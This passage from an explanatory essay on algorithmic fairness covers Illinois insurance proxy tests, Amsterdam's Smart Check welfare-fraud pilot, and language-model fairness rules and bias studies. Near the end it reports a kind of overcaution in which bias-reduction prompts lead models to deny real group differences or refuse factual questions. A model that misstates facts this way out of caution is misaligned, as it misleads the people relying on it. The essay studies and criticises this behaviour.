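Similarly, a bathroom scale that is wrong by two kilos can still give the weight of a coat quite accurately if you weigh the same person with and without it.

In Illinois, leaving out the last term made the standard error about 12 times too large. At Metropolitan Property & Casualty, for example, the estimated effect of local risk on price changed by 12.5 percent when the model included whether the postcode was at least half non-white. That change was 1.3 standard errors under the usual formula and 15.7 under the corrected one. None of the 34 insurers showed a significant proxy effect under the usual formula, but all 34 did under the corrected one. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 insurers whose estimates changed by more than 10 percent, a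 threshold they describe as their own judgement.

The correction matters for any regulator who uses this test, but the 16 flags are weaker evidence of proxy discrimination than they seem. The variable tested was the state's measure of local claims, which was the only rating variable in the public data, and the companies are not known to have used it in their prices. All the insurers quoted for the same postcodes, so $\delta$ is the same for all of them, and the shift is a fixed share of each company's price gap. In the published figures for Metropolitan Property & Casualty, Farmers Automobile and Garrison, the shift is about 9 percent of the gap, measured in logarithms.

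Whether a company is among the 16 flagged therefore depends partly on how strongly its prices follow local risk. USAA Casualty has one of the smallest gaps between minority and white areas, at $35 a year. The test still flags it, because its prices respond so little to local risk that a small shift in that response is large in percentage terms. State Farm has a gap of $92 but is not flagged.

A more basic problem is that this test, when run on prices, passes the worst kind of proxy pricing. The earlier insurer charges builders 620 and nurses 420, although only 40 of the difference comes from the job and the rest comes from sex. Occupation completely explains these prices, so adding sex to the model doesn't change occupation's effect, and the insurer passes. The FTC avoided this problem by testing how well scores predicted claims. In claims data, the effect of occupation would fall from 200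 to 40 once the model included sex. Colorado's 2023 draft applied the test to premiums and approvals, so it would have the same problem.

### How the tolerance decides the verdict

The second test is for conditional demographic parity. Huang and Hooker compared each insurer's quotes in minority and white postcodes after allowing for local claims and for whether the postcode was in Chicago. All 34 insurers charged $34 to $158 a year more in minority postcodes.

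A regulator then has to decide how large a gap to allow and who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a small insurer has an estimated gap of 3 percent, with a margin of error from −3 to 9 percent. The company passes an ordinary significance test because the true gap could be zero. Huang and Hooker prefer an equivalence test, which a company passes only if the whole margin of error lies within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percent, this insurer gets no verdict and has to supply more data. A large insurer with a gap between 0.8 and 1.2 percent fails the ordinary test, because that range excludes zero, but passes the equivalence test. The equivalence test seems better for a regulator, because under the ordinary test a company gains by having too little data.

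The test still needs a tolerance, and Huang and Hooker used two. The dollar gap had to be below $18.51, which is 5 percent of the average premium, as in Colorado's draft. The ratio between prices in minority and white postcodes also had to lie between 0.80 and 1.25, following the four-fifths rule from employment law. All 34 insurers failed the combined test. Huang and Hooker's full results conflict with their statement that no company's margin of error comes close to the limit on the ratio.

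| Rule | Pass | No verdict | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar gap below $18.51 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Half the insurers, 17 companies, meet the ratio limit and fail only the dollar limit. They would pass both if the state raised the dollar limit to $75. The two limits are also badly matched, since a ratio of 1.25 on an average premium of $370 allows a gap of about $92, five times the dollar limit. The four-fifths rule was meant for hiring rates, and a gap that is tolerable there is not obviously tolerable in the price of insurance that drivers must buy. But the 5 percent limit comes from a draft rule for life insurance, and Huang and Hooker acknowledge that nobody has yet derived such limits from the harm higher premiums cause.

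### The industry's objection

The Illinois gaps might also reflect risks that the test did not measure. The claims figures are averages for all insurers from 2012 to 2014, whereas the quotes date from 2017 and each company knows its own losses. The data describe neighbourhoods rather than individuals, and one schoolteacher with excellent credit cannot represent every driver. Several of the 34 companies belong to the same groups. Geico General and Government Employees Insurance, for instance, have identical results, so the data contain fewer than 34 independent pricing decisions.

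In testimony in Colorado, the Insurance Information Institute also objected that the 2017 investigation included postcodes with few insured cars, where a few accidents more or less can make an area look much more dangerous or safer than it is. This affects the parity test too. If the measure of local risk is noisy, the model cannot fully allow for real differences in risk, and some of the remaining difference may appear as a gap between minority and white areas. Huang and Hooker's corrected standard errors do not solve this.

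The institute preferred to compare loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. If companies overcharged minority neighbourhoods, people there would get less back per dollar. An industry group found that insurers paid out 55 cents per dollar of premium in Chicago's minority neighbourhoods and 53.8 cents in its other neighbourhoods. In the rest of Illinois, minority neighbourhoods received 57.2 cents, slightly less than other neighbourhoods. The institute also cited a California review in which one insurer charged 25 percent more in underserved areas, where its losses were 40 percent higher.

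This is good evidence against a large average overcharge. It uses actual premiums and claims, and it fits Colorado's definition better than a test of prices alone. But an average loss ratio can hide unfair prices within a neighbourhood. Suppose half the drivers in an area cost 300 a year and half cost 500, and an insurer charges all of them 400. Premiums match claims for the area, but each low-cost driver pays 100 too much. If the same insurer charges low-cost drivers 300 in white areas, quotes for a careful schoolteacher will show a difference that the loss ratio does not. Equal loss ratios and unequal quotes may therefore both be accurate. To check whether this is happening, a regulator would need claims for drivers who are alike in everything except where they live, and the public data do not contain them.

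### Guessing race from names and addresses

Most insurers would not know their customers' race even with good claims data, and Colorado's law does not require them to ask. Under the 2023 draft, insurers would have to estimate race with BIFSG, which uses a person's first name, surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group.

Random mistakes in this step would make a price gap look smaller, as they did in the scrambled records of customers' sex. But mistakes that depend on the address are related to price, because insurers also use the address to set prices. Suppose 1,000 people live in each of two areas. The first area is 60 percent Black and everyone there pays 500, while the second is 20 percent Black and everyone there pays 400. Black drivers pay 475 on average and the others about 433, a gap of roughly 42. If an auditor labels each person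 by the majority in their area, everyone in the first area counts as Black and nobody in the second does, so the gap appears to be 100. Neighbourhoods in the Illinois data are labelled in much the same way, so the gaps describe what people pay in minority areas rather than what minority drivers pay.

An auditor could use the probabilities themselves, counting each person in the first area as 60 percent Black and each person in the second as 20 percent. This method gives the right answer of 42 in this example, but it would miss any difference between Black and white neighbours, because everyone in the same area gets the same probability. Adding names helps only to the extent that names indicate race. Huang and Hooker cite research showing that an inferred race variable can bias the estimated gap, and that in some cases the true gap cannot be determined from the data.

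The American Academy of Actuaries suggested that Colorado collect the latitude and longitude of each policy, which would make it easier to match drivers to census data on their neighbourhoods. It also suggested making it voluntary for insurers to submit their own estimates of customers' race, since few companies are likely to have them and some may hesitate to share them. The FTC could use Social Security records because Congress had ordered its study, but Colorado's insurers have no comparable source.

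## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Unlike Colorado's insurers, the city had the personal data it needed to count how often the model wrongly flagged men and women, or Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

The city also let outsiders check its work. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains its tests, part of a joint project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data-protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and sent back the totals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints MIT Technology Review's account.

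### After the childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) names a discriminatory algorithm as one of the scandal's causes. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy (*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2025).

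Amsterdam once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, and until 2007 it visited the home of every applicant. When it began designing Smart Check in 2019, it wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes Smart Check's purpose as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

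### What the model predicted

A caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to make this first selection instead of the caseworker. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

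The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label depended partly on the judgement of its staff. If staff had been harsher on some groups, the model would learn the same bias. There is recent evidence of this kind of bias elsewhere in the Dutch system. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports an internal analysis at the national benefits agency UWV, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily.

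Past investigations also represent ordinary applicants poorly. More than half of the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A random sample would have been more representative, but the city would have had to investigate many people without grounds for suspicion.

The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy variables such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

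### Sharing out the wrongful investigations

The city decided that a fair model should wrongly flag the same share of each group, a measure Lighthouse calls the false positive share. It divides the false positives by everyone in the group, unlike the false-positive rate in the COMPAS dispute. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so no group should face them more often than another. It rejected comparing how often flags were wrong in each group because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

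Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants do worse on the last. If the city had used Northpointe's test, it would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

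The city's criterion also protects groups better than it protects individuals, because two groups can bear an equal burden while a non-Dutch applicant who filled in the form correctly is still more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications warranted investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. Suppose the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15 percent of all applicants in each group. It would then have flagged 37 percent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, but only 28 percent of such Dutch applicants.

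### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

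The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The developers knew the project would end if they could not correct the model, and they turned to a method called reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. In a common form of the method, each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups contribute 50. The remaining people in each group are also weighted to add up to 50. Nationality and investigation-worthiness are then unrelated in the weighted data, so inputs that stand in for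 nationality become less useful for prediction.

On the old applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged about the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look.

However, the city had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse found that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

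Reweighting also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often flags were wrong. The impossibility theorems do not imply that every repair to one gap must widen another, so Lighthouse overstates the case when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. A more ordinary explanation is that flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often, and dropping the doubtful ones probably made the rest even more accurate.

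### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The model was biased again, but mostly against the opposite groups.

| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, old applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
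| Reweighted model, old applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Accounts differ on whether the model was more efficient than caseworkers. Lighthouse found that it led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding cases that warranted investigation. But openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than under the old method. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers made their own selection alongside the model. If they did not, as Lighthouse reports, the city could only compare the pilot with caseworkers' decisions about other applicants, so neither claim about efficiency is reliable.

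### Why the correction did not carry over

Lighthouse thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low. A model trained on data in which half the cases warrant investigation will flag too many people when few of them do. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the difference between groups.

The reversal by nationality could be an over-correction. Suppose that, among 100 earlier applicants from each group, the first model wrongly flags 20 non-Dutch and 14 Dutch people. Reweighting lowers the first number by three and raises the second by three, so both become 17. If the first model would have wrongly flagged 17 out of 100 new applicants in each group, the same correction would result in 14 non-Dutch and 20 Dutch people being wrongly flagged. Because reweighting is fitted to the bias in one set of data, it can create bias in another set that had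 none.

Over-correction does not explain the result for men and women. The city never corrected for sex, and on the old applications the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The pilot used the same model, except perhaps for its threshold, so something else must have changed. The new applicants may have been different, or staff may have judged flagged cases differently once their findings had consequences.

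Chance could also plausibly explain the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of everyone, a relative gap of 22 percent would mean that it wrongly flagged about 16.5 percent of women and 13.5 percent of men. That difference of three percentage points is within the margin of error of about three and a half. If the model wrongly flagged more people overall, chance would be a less likely explanation for the same relative gap. In its own evaluation, the city called the bias analysis inconclusive, which seems more accurate than saying that the pilot proved a new bias.

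Lighthouse's reanalysis also has limits. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases when it re-ran the tests, and the results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its earlier bias report. Lighthouse considers the conclusions substantively the same.

### The recipients' council

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and interest-group representatives that advised the city on welfare. But after two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

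The council objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and the developers removed age and several other inputs. But it also argued that running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

No choice of inputs or fairness criterion could meet those last two objections. A model that wrongly flagged every group equally often would still process the data of people who had done nothing wrong. The council's advice was not binding, so it could influence how the city built Smart Check but not whether it did. The elected city council had little more say at that stage, since it learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

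openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role in the model's development. That is true of the inputs, but the people consulted had asked the city to stop, and it went on to a live trial.

In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The council's successor is also an advisory body. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), it has at most twelve seats, and welfare clients or representatives of their organisations hold at least six of them.

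A national campaign has since taken up the view that such systems should not exist. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people or groups are to break a law or rule. Van Trigt (2026) reports that Amnesty wants government algorithms that do this to be banned, and public bodies to stop using them in the meantime.

This position faces a difficulty because a caseworker who picks out suspicious applications is also estimating who has broken the rules. Unless a city investigates everyone, no one or a random selection, somebody has to make that estimate. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, accepted that the existing process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, heavy paperwork and its distrust of recipients. De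 Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

### Why the city stopped, and what its decision shows

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but conceded that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed to stop the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

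Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents Smart Check as having failed even though the city followed all the usual advice on responsible AI. De Zwart thinks the idea was bad from the start and no test could have saved it. The Pulitzer Center article also sets out a more favourable reading, in which the advice worked because the city tested a promising system on a limited number of people, found that it did not work as hoped, and scrapped it before it could do more harm.

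The favourable reading better fits the decision to stop. Smart Check was meant to spare people needless investigations, and the pilot had not clearly shown that it did. But the city stopped mainly because it could not rule out discrimination with certainty. No selection method can meet that standard, and the city's caseworkers had already failed to meet a much easier one. The city would have learned more if it had decided before the pilot how large a gap between groups it would tolerate and how many fewer investigations it expected in return.

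The pessimistic reading is right that passing a fairness test on old data guarantees little. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven, reached a similar conclusion in TU/e's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with her university's news site, Cursor, she says that a model can meet a numerical target in countless ways, many of which do not serve the target's purpose. She still thinks that profiling could be done properly in some cases, though perhaps not cheaply enough to be worthwhile. Nearly thirty Dutch organisations, including government bodies and universities, have since written a non-binding guideline on how to use fairness methods in profiling.

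Amsterdam has given up on using AI to assess welfare applicants, according to Harry Bodaar, one of its policy advisers. Caseworkers once again choose which applications to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to this process was also a decision, because the city's own tests had found it biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

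## Language models and written rules about fairness

Amsterdam's model had one task, so the city could choose a fairness criterion for that task and check whether the model met it. Companies can use a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, for many tasks, from screening job applicants to quoting insurance premiums. Its developer cannot know in advance which groups it will affect or which errors will matter. Developers therefore write their fairness rules mostly in prose and train the model to apply them to cases they did not foresee.

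### One model, many decisions

A mistake in an insurer's pricing model affects that insurer's customers, who can usually try another company. Trying another company helps less when many companies use the same language model. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a fifth of the good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, a good candidate who applies to all five has about a 0.03 percent chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five rely on one model that wrongly rejects the same candidates each time, the chance is 20 percent.

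Some people also use these models directly rather than through a business. In *Financial Services' AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator's Review*, Seers (2026) reports that more than a quarter of British consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Few of them know that the protections for regulated financial services do not apply to these tools.

A developer can test the model but not everything that businesses build with it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) separates harms that arise in the model, in the system around it and in society. It recommends that companies disclose how they use a model and evaluate it under different designs, since a fairness test of the model alone can miss problems introduced by a business's own data and cut-offs.

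### How a written rule gets into a model

An insurer's formula is both the rule and the calculation, so if the insurer changes the weight on distance, every premium that depends on distance changes by a predictable amount.

A developer's written rule affects a language model less directly. The model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, and picks up both facts and stereotypes about groups from it. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers and on grades for the answers it produces. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model also judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and further training favours such answers. The model learns an approximation of the rule, and it may treat two wordings of the same case differently.

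*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' published guidelines for model behavior. The researchers generated prompts to test each statement, had the developers' own models judge the answers, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. Models are imperfect judges, but developers have little reason to call the results biased when their own models did the judging. OpenAI now has its own test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a measure of how well models follow the company's rules.

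### Who can change the instructions

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by their source (OpenAI, 2025). Only OpenAI can set "root" rules, and no one can override them in a conversation. System rules rank next, and OpenAI can vary them between products. The instructions of the business that builds on the model rank third, and the user's rank fourth. Guidelines rank last, and the model can set them aside when the context suggests it should. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

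Anthropic has a similar arrangement. According to The Decoder, its constitution for Claude distinguishes three parties whose instructions the model should weigh: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users.

OpenAI gives businesses broad latitude partly because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose them to rivals. That argument is reasonable for users, but a fairness rule often affects people who are not users. When an insurer's employee asks a model to set car insurance prices, the drivers who will pay them are not in the conversation and may never learn that a model was used. Competition can even hurt the people affected, as it did in the 1880s, when life insurers gained by avoiding Black customers.

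### What the rules require

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec has a root-level section on fairness. The section says that when helping people make decisions, the model should not discriminate or show preference based on protected traits "unless legally or contextually required". It should also apply the same standards to similar situations. In the section's example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

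The example is easy because nobody thinks a student's name bears on the quality of a proof. Insurance is harder because people disagree about who counts as similar. A postcode is relevant to claims and is not a protected trait, so the section on fairness does not settle whether a model may use one that also reveals race. The section also includes no statistical criterion.

The document is more definite about accuracy. If someone asks for average exam scores by ethnicity, the model should find and report them, and refusing breaks the rules. OpenAI allows the model to state differences between groups but restricts how it uses them in decisions about people.

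Neutrality is a weaker requirement than fairness in this scheme, because users and businesses can ask for a one-sided argument but cannot switch off the section on fairness. By default, the model should set out the best arguments on each side of a contested moral question, such as affirmative action, without taking a side. It should still say plainly that slavery is wrong.

The 2026 revision reorganises OpenAI's rules around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and businesses can change. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on applicable law when it explains what root rules are for. This makes a lawful instruction easier to recognise where the law is clear, but the same request from an insurer could be acceptable in one state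 and not in another.

Two other changes are relevant to insurance pricing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values, care, includes following relevant professional norms. Actuarial norms have long favoured prices that match risk. Mowshowitz also found a new note that the model should not get round a prohibition indirectly. One could read this as forbidding a model to use postcode as a substitute for race. However, the note concerns restrictions in general, and an insurer could answer that it uses postcode to predict claims.

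Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mostly describes the character and judgement that the company wants the model to have. The document does not fully apply to some models built for specialised uses, which could matter to an insurer that buys one. Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. But an operator may not turn Claude against the users it is serving, for example by having it illegally discriminate against them based on protected characteristics.

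On contested political questions, the constitution compares Claude to a judge or civil servant, who serves people of all views. Claude should use neutral terms and present balanced information, but not invent balance where the evidence is clear. The document also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons. Discrimination is not among them, so Claude has to weigh fairness against other values unless the discrimination is clearly illegal. For such cases, the constitution suggests asking what a conscientious professional would do in Claude's place. Such a person would follow reasonable policies even when they disagreed with them, and would raise the disagreement openly.

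University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports the law professor's view that the constitution provides concrete tools for interpreting Claude's decisions, although many parts of it are broad principles. Shany also notes that it generally gives Anthropic's interests precedence over those of operators and users. Broad principles are a disadvantage for an insurer that wants to know in advance what the model will do, but they may work better than a fixed rule when a case involves a combination of facts that nobody anticipated.

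In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Thinking Machines, another AI company, tested how much room such documents leave for interpretation. They wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as social equity and business effectiveness, and sent them to 12 leading models. The models' responses differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Some disagreement is expected between companies because their rules differ, but OpenAI's models also broke OpenAI's own rules much more often on the requests where the 12 models disagreed most. The researchers traced many of these cases to gaps or contradictions in the rules.

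### The American order on neutrality

The US government also writes such rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truthful when someone asks for facts, and must prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity. It must also be ideologically neutral, which means its developer may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

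One of the order's complaints was that a model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Founding Fathers, in images. Few people would defend those images as history, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on accuracy would also prohibit them. The difficulty is how the order defines ideology. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example, and includes under that heading both discrimination by race or sex and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

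Suppose a federal agency asks a model why a group has higher insurance costs. Past discrimination might be part of the correct answer, as it was for Black Americans' death rates in the 1890s. A developer who trained the model to avoid the concept of systemic racism would then make it less truthful. The order can allow an answer that mentions discrimination if agencies give the duty of truthfulness priority, but a cautious supplier may find it safer to have the model avoid the subject.

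The order also treats departures from accurate prediction as what needs explaining. But a developer who builds in prices that match expected costs has chosen who should pay, just like one who builds in equal prices. Supporters of the order could fairly reply that a model that only reports expected costs leaves this choice to its user, but that reply does not cover an agent that sets the price.

The White House applied similar reasoning to state law in another executive order in December 2025, warning that a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects. A rule that required equal risk scores for groups with different base rates would do that. But an authority can leave a score alone and change how it is used, for example by limiting how much premiums may vary. Charging two people with different expected costs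 the same premium does not make the predictions of those costs false.

The neutrality order binds suppliers only in their federal contracts, and they can meet part of it by disclosing their instructions and evaluations. It may still affect the models other customers get, because training a separate model for one customer is expensive.

### Tests with loans and job applications

In 2023 Anthropic published one of the first large tests of how a language model decides about people. The researchers, led by Alex Tamkin, used a model to write 70 scenarios in which someone might receive something of value, such as a loan, a job offer or an insurance payout. They then varied the person's age, sex and race, which produced 9,450 prompts, and recorded how likely Claude 2 was to answer yes. They compared each group with a 60-year-old white man by the difference in log-odds,

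$$\log\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{baseline}}}{1-p_{\text{baseline}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of a yes. If the baseline probability is 70 percent, a difference of 0.4 raises it to about 78 percent.

Claude 2's decisions favoured women and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as one stating that discrimination is illegal or that the model must ignore demographic details, brought most of these differences close to zero and otherwise changed the decisions little. This suggested that a business could fix the problem by writing better instructions.

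Later work suggests that anti-bias instructions are less reliable under realistic conditions. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested hiring decisions by commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by several open ones. The instructions worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the candidate's name did not always help, because the models could infer race from a college. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

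Karvonen and Marks then found the patterns of activity inside the open models that correspond to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models were running. This usually reduced the differences to below 1 percent, and always to below 2.5 percent. Most businesses cannot do this to a commercial model because they have no access to its internals.

The direction of the bias varies. Jiafu An and colleagues, also in 2025, had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower than white men, and the differences could change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. In 2024, Donald Bowen and colleagues tested models on mortgage applications and found that they recommended refusing more loans to Black applicants than to white applicants with identical finances. A Black applicant needed a credit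 score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval. In this study, a simple instruction to avoid bias removed most of the gap in approvals.

These studies used different models, tasks and wordings, so their conflicting results do not cancel out. Developers have also replaced nearly all the models involved. The safest conclusion is that a fairness result from one use of a model is poor evidence about another use of the same model, which is a problem for developers who hope to certify a model once for every customer.

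OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* examines a related question, whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. Across six models and 66 tasks, fewer than 1 percent of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. This is reassuring for someone who wants help with an email, but the figure does not cover decisions about other people.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

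All the hiring and lending tests above assume that changing a person's race or sex should leave the answer unchanged. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found this assumption in most fairness benchmarks for language models. Of the 37 they examined, 32 were of a kind that a model could pass by ignoring group differences. They note that Anthropic's 2023 scenarios included dating, and that a model counted as biased if a person's age or sex affected its answer about whether someone should go out with them.

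A language model that ignores differences between groups can make plain mistakes. American law requires men but not women to register for the draft, and a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Jews. Wang and colleagues report that Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women.

They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. Four sets concern facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. The other four concern values, such as which of two stereotypes does more harm. On the questions where the groups differ, let $A$ be the number of correct answers, $B$ the number that pick the wrong group, and $C$ the number that wrongly treat the groups as the same. The first measure is

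$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}.$$

A model that always answers "both the same" scores zero, and one that picks among the three answers at random scores a third. But a model that never answers "both the same" and guesses between the groups scores about a half, so a second measure is needed to test whether the model distinguishes between the groups only when it should.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that this ability was distinct from what older benchmarks measure, and that more capable models did not necessarily have it. Common ways of reducing bias could weaken the ability. Prompts asking a model to avoid prejudice, similar to those that worked for Claude 2 in 2023, sometimes led the model to deny a factual difference.

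The four sets on values are easier to dispute. In one, the correct answer can be that employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans to an occupation where they are underrepresented. A federal buyer applying the neutrality order might count that answer as a fault. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values in these sets, and advise against averaging the eight scores. This advice is sound because an average would mix knowledge of the law with agreement about affirmative action.

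*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a different explanation for such failures. Models may have the relevant information about a difference but default to equal treatment because it is simpler than identifying the difference and deciding what follows from it. The paper proposes having the model first identify which differences matter in the context, then make the decision. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this did significantly better than asking for the decision directly. If the explanation is right, a business can correct some of these errors by changing its prompts, without waiting for a new model. Asking a model to look for differences could also lead it to treat irrelevant ones as relevant, so a business would need to test the prompts both on questions where differences should matter and on questions where they should not.

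### Whether the risk estimates are calibrated

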